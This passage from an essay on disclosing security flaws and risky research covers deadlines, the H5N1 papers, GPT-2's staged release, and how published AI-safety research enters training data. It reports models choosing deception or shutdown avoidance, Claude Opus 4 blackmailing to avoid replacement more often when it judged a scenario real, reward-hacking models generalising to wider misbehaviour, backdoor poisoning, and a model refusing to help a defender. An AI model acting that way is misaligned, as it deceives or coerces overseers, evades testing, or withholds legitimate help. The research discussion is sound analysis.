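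Madhavapeddy considers two other responses. Google's Chrome browser sends fixes directly to users, but the maintainer of a library cannot update all the products that contain it. Cloud companies can block an attack on their own networks before it reaches customers, but open-source projects have no such network.

Maintainers also cannot simply work faster. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention. The wait for a catalogue number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so he had to release fixes without one. Madhavapeddy adds that writing a patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than writing an attack,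 and that many maintainers have no access to the strongest models. Fable's refusal to help him illustrates Moussouris's complaint that safeguards get in defenders' way.

### Vague public warnings

When there is no fix to release, a finder may want to warn the public without giving details. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) argues that AI agents have made such warnings useless, because one vague enough to be safe would be almost meaningless.

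That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because the value of a hint depends on how much searching it saves. "Path handling in this small library" leaves an agent very little to search, but "a serious flaw in this operating system" leaves millions of lines of code. It also matters whether the attacker can practise unseen. Anyone can download open-source code and let an agent attack a private copy for hours, but the developer may notice attempts to jailbreak a model that runs only on its own servers.

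Protective advice can also help attackers, since telling people to turn off a feature reveals where the flaw is. During the PHP embargo, mitigation advice sent to a few infrastructure providers may have leaked. Publishing such advice is usually still worth the risk when it works and people can follow it immediately. A warning that points to the flaw but gives nobody anything to do is much harder to justify.

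An AI agent can replace the colleague who tries to reproduce the attack from a draft warning. The warning probably reveals too much if the agent finds the flaw when given the warning, but not when given a false hint or no hint. Madhavapeddy ran this kind of test in minutes. The finder should run the model on their own computer, because using a company's hosted model would reveal the unpublished flaw to that company.

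### Research that becomes training data

Published research on AI misbehaviour may also end up in the training data of later models. If a laboratory posts thousands of transcripts in which a model pretends to accept its training while planning to keep its old preferences, a later model trained on them may learn that this is how AI systems behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI has this effect. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, showing AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's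 documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One action was always misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, topics in the artificial documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
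| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models behave somewhat worse, since the model that saw little of it did better on both sets of questions. But the extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and none on topics they did not cover. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent may reflect a weaker preference for good behaviour rather than a preference for bad.

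Those documents also amounted to more than five billion tokens, far more than any laboratory would publish about one finding. Souly and colleagues did find that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor regardless of how much other text a model is trained on. But a backdoor links one unusual phrase to one response, which is probably easier to teach than a general disposition. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to change a model's general behaviour.

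The differences partly persisted after the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that safety training may remove a behaviour more easily if the model has seen a lot of it. Adding the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, however, produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

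These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each only once. Larger models working as agents might react differently. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers in more realistic conditions. Models that had learned to cheat on how their tasks were scored began to misbehave more widely, and standard safety training corrected this in chat but not when they worked as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used training documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour. What a text implies about an AI's misconduct may therefore matter as much as how often it mentions the misconduct.

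A model could also learn from published research how researchers test it. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a student seeing the exam in advance. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 6.5 percent of cases when it concluded it was being tested and in 55.1 percent when it concluded the situation was real. Those figures are a good reason to worry about models that can recognise tests, but they do not show that Opus 4 learned to do so from published research, because the scenario may have looked artificial.

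### Keeping research out of training data

A researcher can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every sensitive file and ask developers to discard any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort and leaves the files open to human readers. If a model can reproduce the string, outsiders also learn that some page containing it was in the training data. But developers have to choose to filter, and the string disappears when someone quotes, summarises or translates the file. The string also makes the files easy to find for anyone who wants to collect examples of misbehaviour.

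Developers can filter training text by topic without help from researchers, as Tice and colleagues did. Their list of terms flagged 9.3 percent of the main training text, including much harmless discussion of AI. The model trained on the remaining text still chose the misaligned action 31 percent of the time on the topics that the artificial documents covered.

The third option is to keep raw transcripts off the open web and give them to people who ask. This stops automated collection, at least until somebody reposts them. It also makes the research harder to check. Readers of a summary may learn that a model deceived its users in a fifth of cases, but they need the transcripts to judge whether "deceived" is the right word. Having to ask also discourages researchers without connections, as it may with the protein screening data.

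Withholding findings about how models behave probably harms human researchers more than it protects future models. A developer can counter the effect of such findings by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data, which worked far better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' tests. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of initial training achieved most of the benefit. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, but the remedy does not depend on every researcher staying quiet. Tice and colleagues published their models and all their artificial documents, including those about badly behaved AI, so that others could study the differences.

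The argument is weaker for details of how developers catch misbehaviour. Good examples do not remove what a model has learned about how a monitoring system works, and Tice and colleagues accept that developers may still need to filter detailed discussions of how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The argument is also weaker for test questions. A laboratory can publish its results and a few sample questions, then release the rest once it has stopped using the test.

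## Having the decision reviewed

The person who decides how much to publish has usually worked on the flaw for months and hopes to get credit for finding it. Somebody else should check the decision before the paper appears, but every possible reviewer either lacks some of the information or has a stake in the outcome.

### The possible reviewers

| Reviewer | What they know best | What may sway them |
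|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Whether the work is correct and how hard it would be to repeat | Friendship, rivalry or a wish to build on the work |
| The finder's employer | Its own products and unpublished defences | Reputation, lawsuits and trade secrets |
| A journal or conference | What the field already knows | The attention that a striking paper brings |
| A government board | Secret information about who might misuse the work | Ties to the departments that appoint it or fund the research |

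Colleagues can answer within days, but they tend to share the finder's assumptions and cannot stop a paper, whereas an employer often can. A journal usually sees the paper last, after drafts have circulated and there is less left to keep secret. A government board may have the best information about attackers, but if that information is secret, the board cannot fully explain its advice to the people who have to follow it.

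### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research teams found that the bird-flu virus H5N1 could change to spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent one to Nature. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those with known infections had died. Until then, nobody had been sure the virus could become able to spread between mammals.

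The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. The board's members unanimously recommended publishing the basic result without the methods or details, and called this "unprecedented" in the life sciences. They explained their advice in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). On 20 December 2011, NIH, the US medical research agency that had funded both studies, announced in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* that the health department had passed the advice to the authors and editors. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back.

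NIH also promised a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them, but the government never had one ready. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They concluded that removing the details was "not viable" for these two papers. Nobody could quickly arrange a way to decide who qualified for access, send them the material securely and keep it confidential across many countries with different laws. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) adds that American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were another obstacle.

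Some participants in Geneva also noted that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed. This objection is serious because even a perfect system of access would not have overcome it. But it applies only to experts, and removing the details might still have hindered people who needed instructions. The protein-design researchers of 2025 had an advantage because IBBIS could vet applicants for them.

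The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then the authors had revised their papers, and the members had also received unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature and a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the risks. The majority thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that both caused severe disease and spread through the air. The minority thought that Fouchier's mutations did, and that his paper could help somebody misuse the work in the near future.

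They also disagreed about what defenders would gain. The majority expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The majority also argued that other countries might cooperate less on influenza if they thought the United States was withholding useful information.

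Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, charged in a leaked letter that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself. Amy Patterson of NIH replied that members had received the draft agenda on 21 March and that she could find no comments from him about it, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre, but it reported both sides. Patterson's reply does not show that the speakers were balanced. NIH belongs to the department that convened the meeting, so the people who had paid for the experiments also ran the review. But the Geneva group had already preferred full publication, although some of its participants also had a stake.

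The board's final advice fell just short of full disclosure. Osterholm wrote that Fouchier had told the board about a further result not in his paper, and the board asked that information that would let someone build a virus with both dangerous properties be left out. Osterholm complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the board (NIH (2012)). The Dutch government separately reviewed Fouchier's work. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Nature's editor had said the journal was "delighted" by the board's reversal. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June in a free-to-read issue devoted to H5N1. The blog emptywheel immediately called the board's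 fears "entirely unfounded". No known attack has followed, but that is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event that might have killed millions of people.

### Reviewing the research before it starts

The board concluded that reviewers should deal with such risks early in a project rather than when a paper is ready to print. On 29 March 2012 the US government adopted a policy of regularly reviewing the research it funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Officials have replaced or extended this policy several times, most recently in July 2026.

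The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research should not happen anywhere because its potential benefits do not outweigh its risks. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could give a biological agent harmful new properties and have serious consequences for society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), the policy covers any biological agent, while earlier rules relied mainly on lists. Research institutions must check all their life-sciences projects, and a body independent of the funding agencies reviews uncertain cases. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports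 that agencies have 120 days to issue guidance and that the policy is due to take effect in mid-November.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a campaign group, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the ban and wrote that it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought that its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The government's 2025 suspensions support the complaint that the restrictions are too broad, since about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

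A funding ban does little for a finder who already has a dangerous result. It does not cover all privately funded work, which the government hopes to regulate through a new law. Wain-Hobson points out that it also leaves out most research done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor research combining AI and biology. The 2025 protein-design study is probably the kind of work that group would monitor, since its sequences existed only on computers.

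### GPT-2 and staged release

AI researchers had no equivalent of the biosecurity board in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI reviewed the release itself. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text, so it published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model. It then released larger versions in steps while looking for signs of misuse, and released the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release.

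Staged release lets a laboratory stop before the most dangerous step if an earlier one causes trouble. But the laboratory has to notice the trouble, and it cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. A careful propagandist would have kept quiet about using GPT-2. Staged release also works only if it is hard for anyone else to build the next version. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, the two Brown University students released their copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

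The students argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so releasing theirs would help defenders. Other critics used the familiar arguments against secrecy in software. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that those arguments came from a field in which publication often leads to a patch, and no patch stops people from believing what they read. The critics were right that OpenAI could not keep the model exclusive for long, but they had a much weaker case that publishing it would help defenders more than attackers.

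The obvious fault in this review process was its lack of independence. OpenAI had built the model, judged how dangerous it was and set the timetable, and it got a great deal of publicity from the claim that the model might be too dangerous to release. It shared larger versions with outside researchers before the public release, but it chose those researchers. In its favour, OpenAI explained its reasons, let critics argue with them and eventually released everything it had held back.

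### Present practice in AI

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) drew on two years of meetings held partly in response to GPT-2. The Partnership is a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, universities and campaign groups. It made six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what their work adds, why they did it, what harm might follow and how much computing it took.
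- Researchers should make discussion of possible harm a normal part of their work.
- Research leaders should review the possible consequences early, while a project can still change.
- Research leaders should praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously the authors have considered the consequences.
- Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, by experts from several disciplines, to decide what to do about papers that pose serious risks.

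Reporting how much computing the work took shows who has the resources to repeat it. The Partnership separates the last two recommendations because someone who can judge an experiment well may not be able to judge how criminals would use it. It also warns conferences not to base decisions only on the risks that authors admit to, since authors would then have a reason to hide the worst ones.

The Partnership acknowledges that its advice has costs. Peer reviewers are already overworked, people may fill in a form without much thought, and a published list of possible misuses may prompt some of them. It suggests considering an advisory board like the NSABB for AI, but notes that the NSABB was an American body. Also, because the NSABB reversed its advice on the bird-flu papers, nobody learned whether the scientists and journals would have followed the first version.

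In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and it introduced a checklist the next year. By 2025 the checklist included a question about the safeguards authors had put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and reviewers could refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required a discussion of ethics in every paper submitted for 2025. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy told authors that giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication was consistent with their duties, and that longer periods should be exceptional.

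These rules work best for ordinary bugs, since no vendor could remove a weakness like prompt injection in 90 days. Conference review also does little to keep a flaw secret, because many AI researchers post their papers online before a conference accepts them. But it can persuade authors to think about disclosure earlier, since they know someone will ask about it.

Outside evaluators, who test AI models without working for the developer, have a newer obligation to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. This is one of the minimum conditions for independent evaluations in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It lets outsiders compare what an evaluator does with what it promised. Transluce, which wrote its policy to meet this requirement, says it will generally not keep a security vulnerability in a public system from the public for more than 60 days after telling the developer,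 unless the two agree otherwise. But the policy also allows Transluce to withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for downloadable models that nobody can repair. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether it uses that exception properly.

Developers review most of their research themselves. The Partnership found that some companies had set up internal reviews but rarely published details, so it was often unclear how much, or at what stage, they considered harm to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, made a similar complaint about testing, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*).

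### Whether internal review protects the public or the company

Critics charge that companies use internal review to protect their reputations and trade secrets in the name of safety. The companies' own interests make this plausible. In its online guidance, the Partnership on AI lists the benefits of internal review for an organisation, including fewer public relations and legal problems, more public trust and evidence of diligence to show regulators. It also warns of companies that adopt very restrictive release policies to protect intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

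One test of the charge is what a company withholds. A reviewer concerned only with safety would hold back what helps attackers and publish the rest, however embarrassing. The data-poisoning study passes this test fairly well. Anthropic helped publish a result that reflects badly on products like its own, and the researchers withheld the code. The bug-bounty contracts do worse because they also restrict disclosure of facts that would embarrass the developer without helping attackers much, such as how long a repair took.

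It is harder to test whether a company is withholding details to protect trade secrets, because the same details often help both attackers and competitors. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training method and data. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason counted. A company that would have kept the details secret for commercial reasons anyway loses nothing by also citing safety, so outsiders should not treat the secrecy as evidence of caution.

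The charge is therefore right about some decisions, but the public cannot tell whether it is right about many others. Companies could make this easier to judge by recording separately what they withhold for safety and for business reasons, and by letting an outsider read the record in confidence. The Partnership suggests that authors disclose any changes their employer made to a paper, though it admits this would be hard to enforce. Academic researchers face pressures too, since they need publications to get jobs, which may bias them towards publishing too much.

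### Questions for a reviewer

Some of these questions come from the Partnership's guidance for authors, and others from the cases above.

- What would the paper give attackers that they cannot already get, and which attackers lack it?
- Who could act on the warning, do they have the means, and have they heard it yet?
- How likely is another team to make the same discovery, and how soon?
- If the authors regretted publishing a year from now, what would have happened? What if they regretted staying silent?
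- Could a specialist work out the missing parts from what remains, or from the authors' earlier papers?
- If the authors withhold something, who will be able to see it, and who will decide?
- What do the reviewer and the employer gain from each possible answer?

The question about regret is useful because it covers both mistakes. Reviewers have a reason to be too cautious, as do the gatekeepers who vet applicants for withheld data.

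A review has probably failed if it began after the paper was finished, when only the wording could change, or if nobody involved knew how defenders would use the result. It has also failed if the reviewers recommended sharing details through a channel that did not exist, as the biosecurity board did in 2011. Decisions that always suit the employer are another bad sign. If researchers start avoiding the review because it is slow, the reviewers will see only papers from people who were already careful.

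A reversal is not by itself a sign of failure. The biosecurity board changed its advice after receiving new information, and it published its reasons, including the minority's, so outsiders could see what its members disagreed about. If a reviewer gives no reasons, the authors cannot tell what new evidence would change the decision, and nobody can later learn whether it was a good one.

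## Setting the publication date

After the finder and any reviewers decide what to publish, they must choose a date. A deadline is a publication date that the finder gives the vendor at the start and keeps whether or not the vendor is ready. It gives the vendor a reason to act, because no company wants its customers to read about an unfixed flaw. It also limits how long the finder, the vendor and perhaps some attackers know about the flaw while the people at risk do not.

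Google's Project Zero popularized the 90-day deadline. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. According to Project Zero (2019), many vendors took over six months to release a fix, and some never fixed the flaw.

### Project Zero's record

By 29 July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them before users could get a patch, so vendors fixed 95.5 percent in time. That figure includes patches released during a 14-day extension, which Project Zero introduced in February 2015 for vendors whose patch was nearly ready. After that date, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. About one patch in eight came in those last two weeks, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline they are given.

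The 95.5 percent figure covers reports marked "New" or "Fixed", so it seems to leave out reports that the vendor declined to fix. Vendors declined to fix 14 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, or 3.7 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google*. Flaws that no vendor can remove would often be in that group, so the 95.5 percent figure is a poor guide to what happens to them.

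For flaws that vendors can fix, there is some evidence that publication deadlines lead to faster fixes. The average time to a fix fell from 80 days to 52 over three years. Project Zero also reports that one vendor began responding 40 percent faster and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google cautioned that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish. This supports the claim that deadlines put pressure on vendors, but a researcher unknown to the vendor should not expect the same speed.

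### The patch gap

A patch protects users only after they install it, and the patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Tim Willis of Project Zero describes an earlier delay, which he calls the "upstream patch gap". If a chip maker repairs its driver, for example, phone makers have to build the repair into their own updates before users can install it.

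Finders have to decide whether to allow for this gap, and Project Zero has changed its mind more than once. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even if the vendor had patched the flaw weeks earlier. A vendor could give its users more time to update by patching sooner. But vendors did not patch noticeably sooner, according to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, and they still worried that the details would appear before most users had updated.

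In 2021 Project Zero switched to a "90+30" rule. Vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the release. For example, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90 and none was about to arrive, the team published on day 90.

In 2025 it also began a trial in which it published the vendor's name, the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Willis hoped that companies further down the chain would then know to ask for the repair, and he expected the notices to be of no material help to attackers. As with other vague warnings, that is more likely to be true for a large product than for a small library.

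### The November 2026 changes

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the 14-day extension.

Silvanovich's main reason is that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several parties will find the same one. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so quickly that she considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume there is no delay. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to build a working attack from published patches for React, a widely used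 web framework. This used to take experienced specialists days.

If attackers can read a patch this easily, waiting 30 days hides the details mainly from defenders, and Silvanovich thinks the delay can give users a false sense of secrecy. But a detailed report still saves work for attackers who are less skilled or less well equipped than Anand.

The new rule is close to the one that Project Zero tried in 2020 and gave up. It gives users more time to install a patch when the vendor is quick. A patch on day 47 now gives them 43 days before the details appear instead of 30, but a patch on day 83 gives them only seven. Once the period is 30 days, a patch on day 25 will leave only five days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys pointed out that organisations that patch monthly will be slower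 than disclosure.

Another reason was the growing number of flaws. Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer argue with vendors over each one. Those arguments were often about whether a flaw counted as fixed, which is hard to judge if, for instance, a vendor has only switched off the affected feature. The team will still track fixes, but they will not affect the publication date.

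Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws its models find in other people's software. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the period drops from 90 days to 30 if the severity is high or critical and to 45 otherwise. If the maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Its reasons are much the same as Project Zero's. It says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

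Anthropic kept more flexibility than Project Zero did. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that Anthropic may give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and that it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. But Anthropic aims to share "details" at the deadline or when the patch comes out, whichever is earlier. This earlier notice is presumably a summary, but the policy doesn't specify how much Anthropic would reveal about a flaw that still has no patch.

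Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its publication date. Project Zero ignores severity because a more severe flaw does more harm, but attackers are no more likely to find it. The simple model of publication given earlier partly supports this. Doubling a flaw's severity doubles both H and G, so it does not change whether publishing reduces harm. However, maintainers with a hundred reports must choose which flaws to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws directs them to the worst ones.

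### Objections to shorter deadlines

Before it set the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They worried most that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero responded by spreading the change over almost 14 months.

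Vendors also objected that a strict deadline gives them a reason to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, a problem that a gradual schedule does not solve. Project Zero acknowledges in its FAQ that some vendors already do this, and hopes that vendors will rank flaws by impact once more researchers set deadlines. That might happen if every report came with the same deadline, but vendors would then have to miss many of the deadlines.

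Critics are more worried about maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up". Josh Bressers, who directs vulnerability disclosure at VulnCheck, thinks security teams are well past the point where they could cope by patching faster. VulnCheck has counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 so far, more than twice the total for 2025.

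Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, apart from one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can fix a flaw in that time when a respected team sends a well-written report, but weaker evidence about what happens when reports arrive in bulk. By 2 November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 open-source projects but, as far as Anthropic knew, had fixed far fewer. This does not mean that most will stay unfixed, because many of the reports were probably recent and more than half had gone to maintainers without an outside check.

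Anthropic has not always kept to its own 90-day deadline either. In November it acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the limit without becoming public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The new limit may get maintainers to act sooner if they had little reason to hurry while Anthropic was not enforcing the old one, but it is hard to see how it would help any who could not finish a fix in 90 days. Anthropic promises to suggest a patch or mitigation where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

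Some maintainers wanted shorter deadlines themselves. GNOME, a volunteer-run project that makes desktop software for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026. Michael Catanzaro, who ran its security tracking, had noticed that maintainers either fixed a valid report within a few weeks or left it until the deadline, so the longer period achieved little. The Linux kernel project now immediately discloses reports that appear to be AI-generated, reasoning that attackers probably know of anything an AI can find. Catanzaro thought this too harsh because it could pressure maintainers to rush a fix.

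His own case also supports the critics. Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorter its disclosure window* (2026) reports that the work had worn on him after more than five years. He planned to stop tracking new reports on 1 November, and nobody else was doing the job.

Milenkovic thought the vendors' objections fair but argued that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. An incident from spring 2026 shows how that can happen. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Attackers were using the flaw within a day. A 30-day deadline would not have prevented this, since even five days was too long. Vendors need a way to protect users without a patch, as they do when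 no patch is possible.

### When no fix can come

Even when a vendor cannot fix a flaw, a deadline can press the vendor for a mitigation, such as a better filter or fewer privileges for an AI assistant, and can stop the finder from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws does not carry over to flaws with no ready fix. Its FAQ argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers, because a typical report describes only one step of an attack and anyone with the skills to build the rest could manage without the report. It adds that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. But the FAQ also says that attackers who rely on public reports prefer flaws that need little further work, such as design flaws, and many flaws with no ready fix are of that kind. Making a master key by the method in Blaze's paper took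 little skill, and no patch followed. Project Zero also wrote the FAQ before language models could do much of the work of turning a report into an attack.

Project Zero had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, according to the FAQ page. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, which it kept private for 216 days. Four other extensions were for flaws that let an attacker break into a phone's modem over the internet, which it published after 136 to 174 days. Four more were for flaws that attackers were already using, where the original deadline was seven days.

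The extra time for Spectre was useful because companies were building mitigations. Project Zero applies its normal deadline to hardware and believes this has encouraged manufacturers to invest in security. It accepts, however, that old designs can make quick repairs very difficult, and Silvanovich writes that Project Zero will continue to make rare exceptions. She also urges every vendor to plan how it would protect users without a patch, since attackers may find a flaw before defenders do.

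Under a different rule on the FAQ page, Project Zero published its report immediately if the vendor said it could not or would not fix the flaw, and included its own assessment of the vendor's answer. This discouraged vendors from dismissing reports carelessly. But a company that admitted it had no fix lost the rest of its 90 days, while one that claimed to be working on a fix kept them. The new policy does not list this case among its exceptions, so a report on such a flaw may now wait for the same date as any other.

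Anthropic allows more time for flaws that need a change to a specification, the published rules that let different products work together. Every product that follows the rules may then have to change. It also allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. In these cases it works out a timetable with the vendor. When a finding affects many projects at once, it aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes. This suits an attack class better than a fixed date does, but Anthropic sets no outer limit. If it had to wait until everyone was ready, publication on a class like prompt injection could be delayed for a very long time.

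Transluce usually limits the wait before publication to 60 days, and will agree to a longer one only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. But the limit covers only what Transluce classes as security vulnerabilities. Most findings without a feasible fix fall outside that class, so Transluce decides case by case when to publish them.

The benefit of waiting to publish depends on what somebody will do with the time. If people can protect themselves by choosing differently, each day of delay leaves them using something they might have avoided. For example, a report that one chatbot handles talk of suicide badly can help a parent choose a chatbot for a child, and it gives attackers almost no useful information. In such a case the finder should publish at once, or perhaps after giving the developer a few days to point out factual mistakes.

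The argument is weaker if every product has the same flaw or if people cannot switch, as when a hospital cannot replace its equipment in response to a news story. It fails if the report would help attackers much more than customers, as one containing a working universal jailbreak would.

### A worked example

Suppose a finder reports a serious flaw in a popular program on 1 March 2027. The table shows when the details would become public.

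| What the vendor does | Project Zero's 60-day rule | Anthropic's rule for serious flaws | Project Zero's former 90+30 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a patch on 21 March | 30 April | Outline on 21 March, full details on 20 April | 20 April |
| Releases a patch on 20 April | 30 April | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension | 20 May |
| Releases no patch | 30 April | 31 March | 30 May |

If Anthropic judged the flaw less serious, its deadline would be 15 April. If attackers were already using it, both organisations would aim for 8 March. Project Zero's rule would give users ten days to install the 20 April patch before publication, whereas Anthropic's rule would lead to publication before the patch, even with the extension.

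Now suppose the flaw is a whole class of attacks with no fix. On 10 March the vendor replies that it can block the examples in the report but not the class, and that competing products have the same weakness. Project Zero would still publish on 30 April unless it made an exception. Anthropic would probably negotiate a timetable, which might run for a year. Transluce could publish in March if it thought customers would benefit and attackers would not, or withhold the attack details permanently if it thought the opposite.

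These results are too far apart for the finder to simply borrow one of the deadlines. The finder could reasonably keep 30 April as the date for describing the class of flaw and telling users how to reduce their exposure, but hold back the working examples. The finder would tell the competing vendors in March, so they have the same time to prepare. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. But for a class of flaw, that practice would leave the competitors to learn of it from the public notice.

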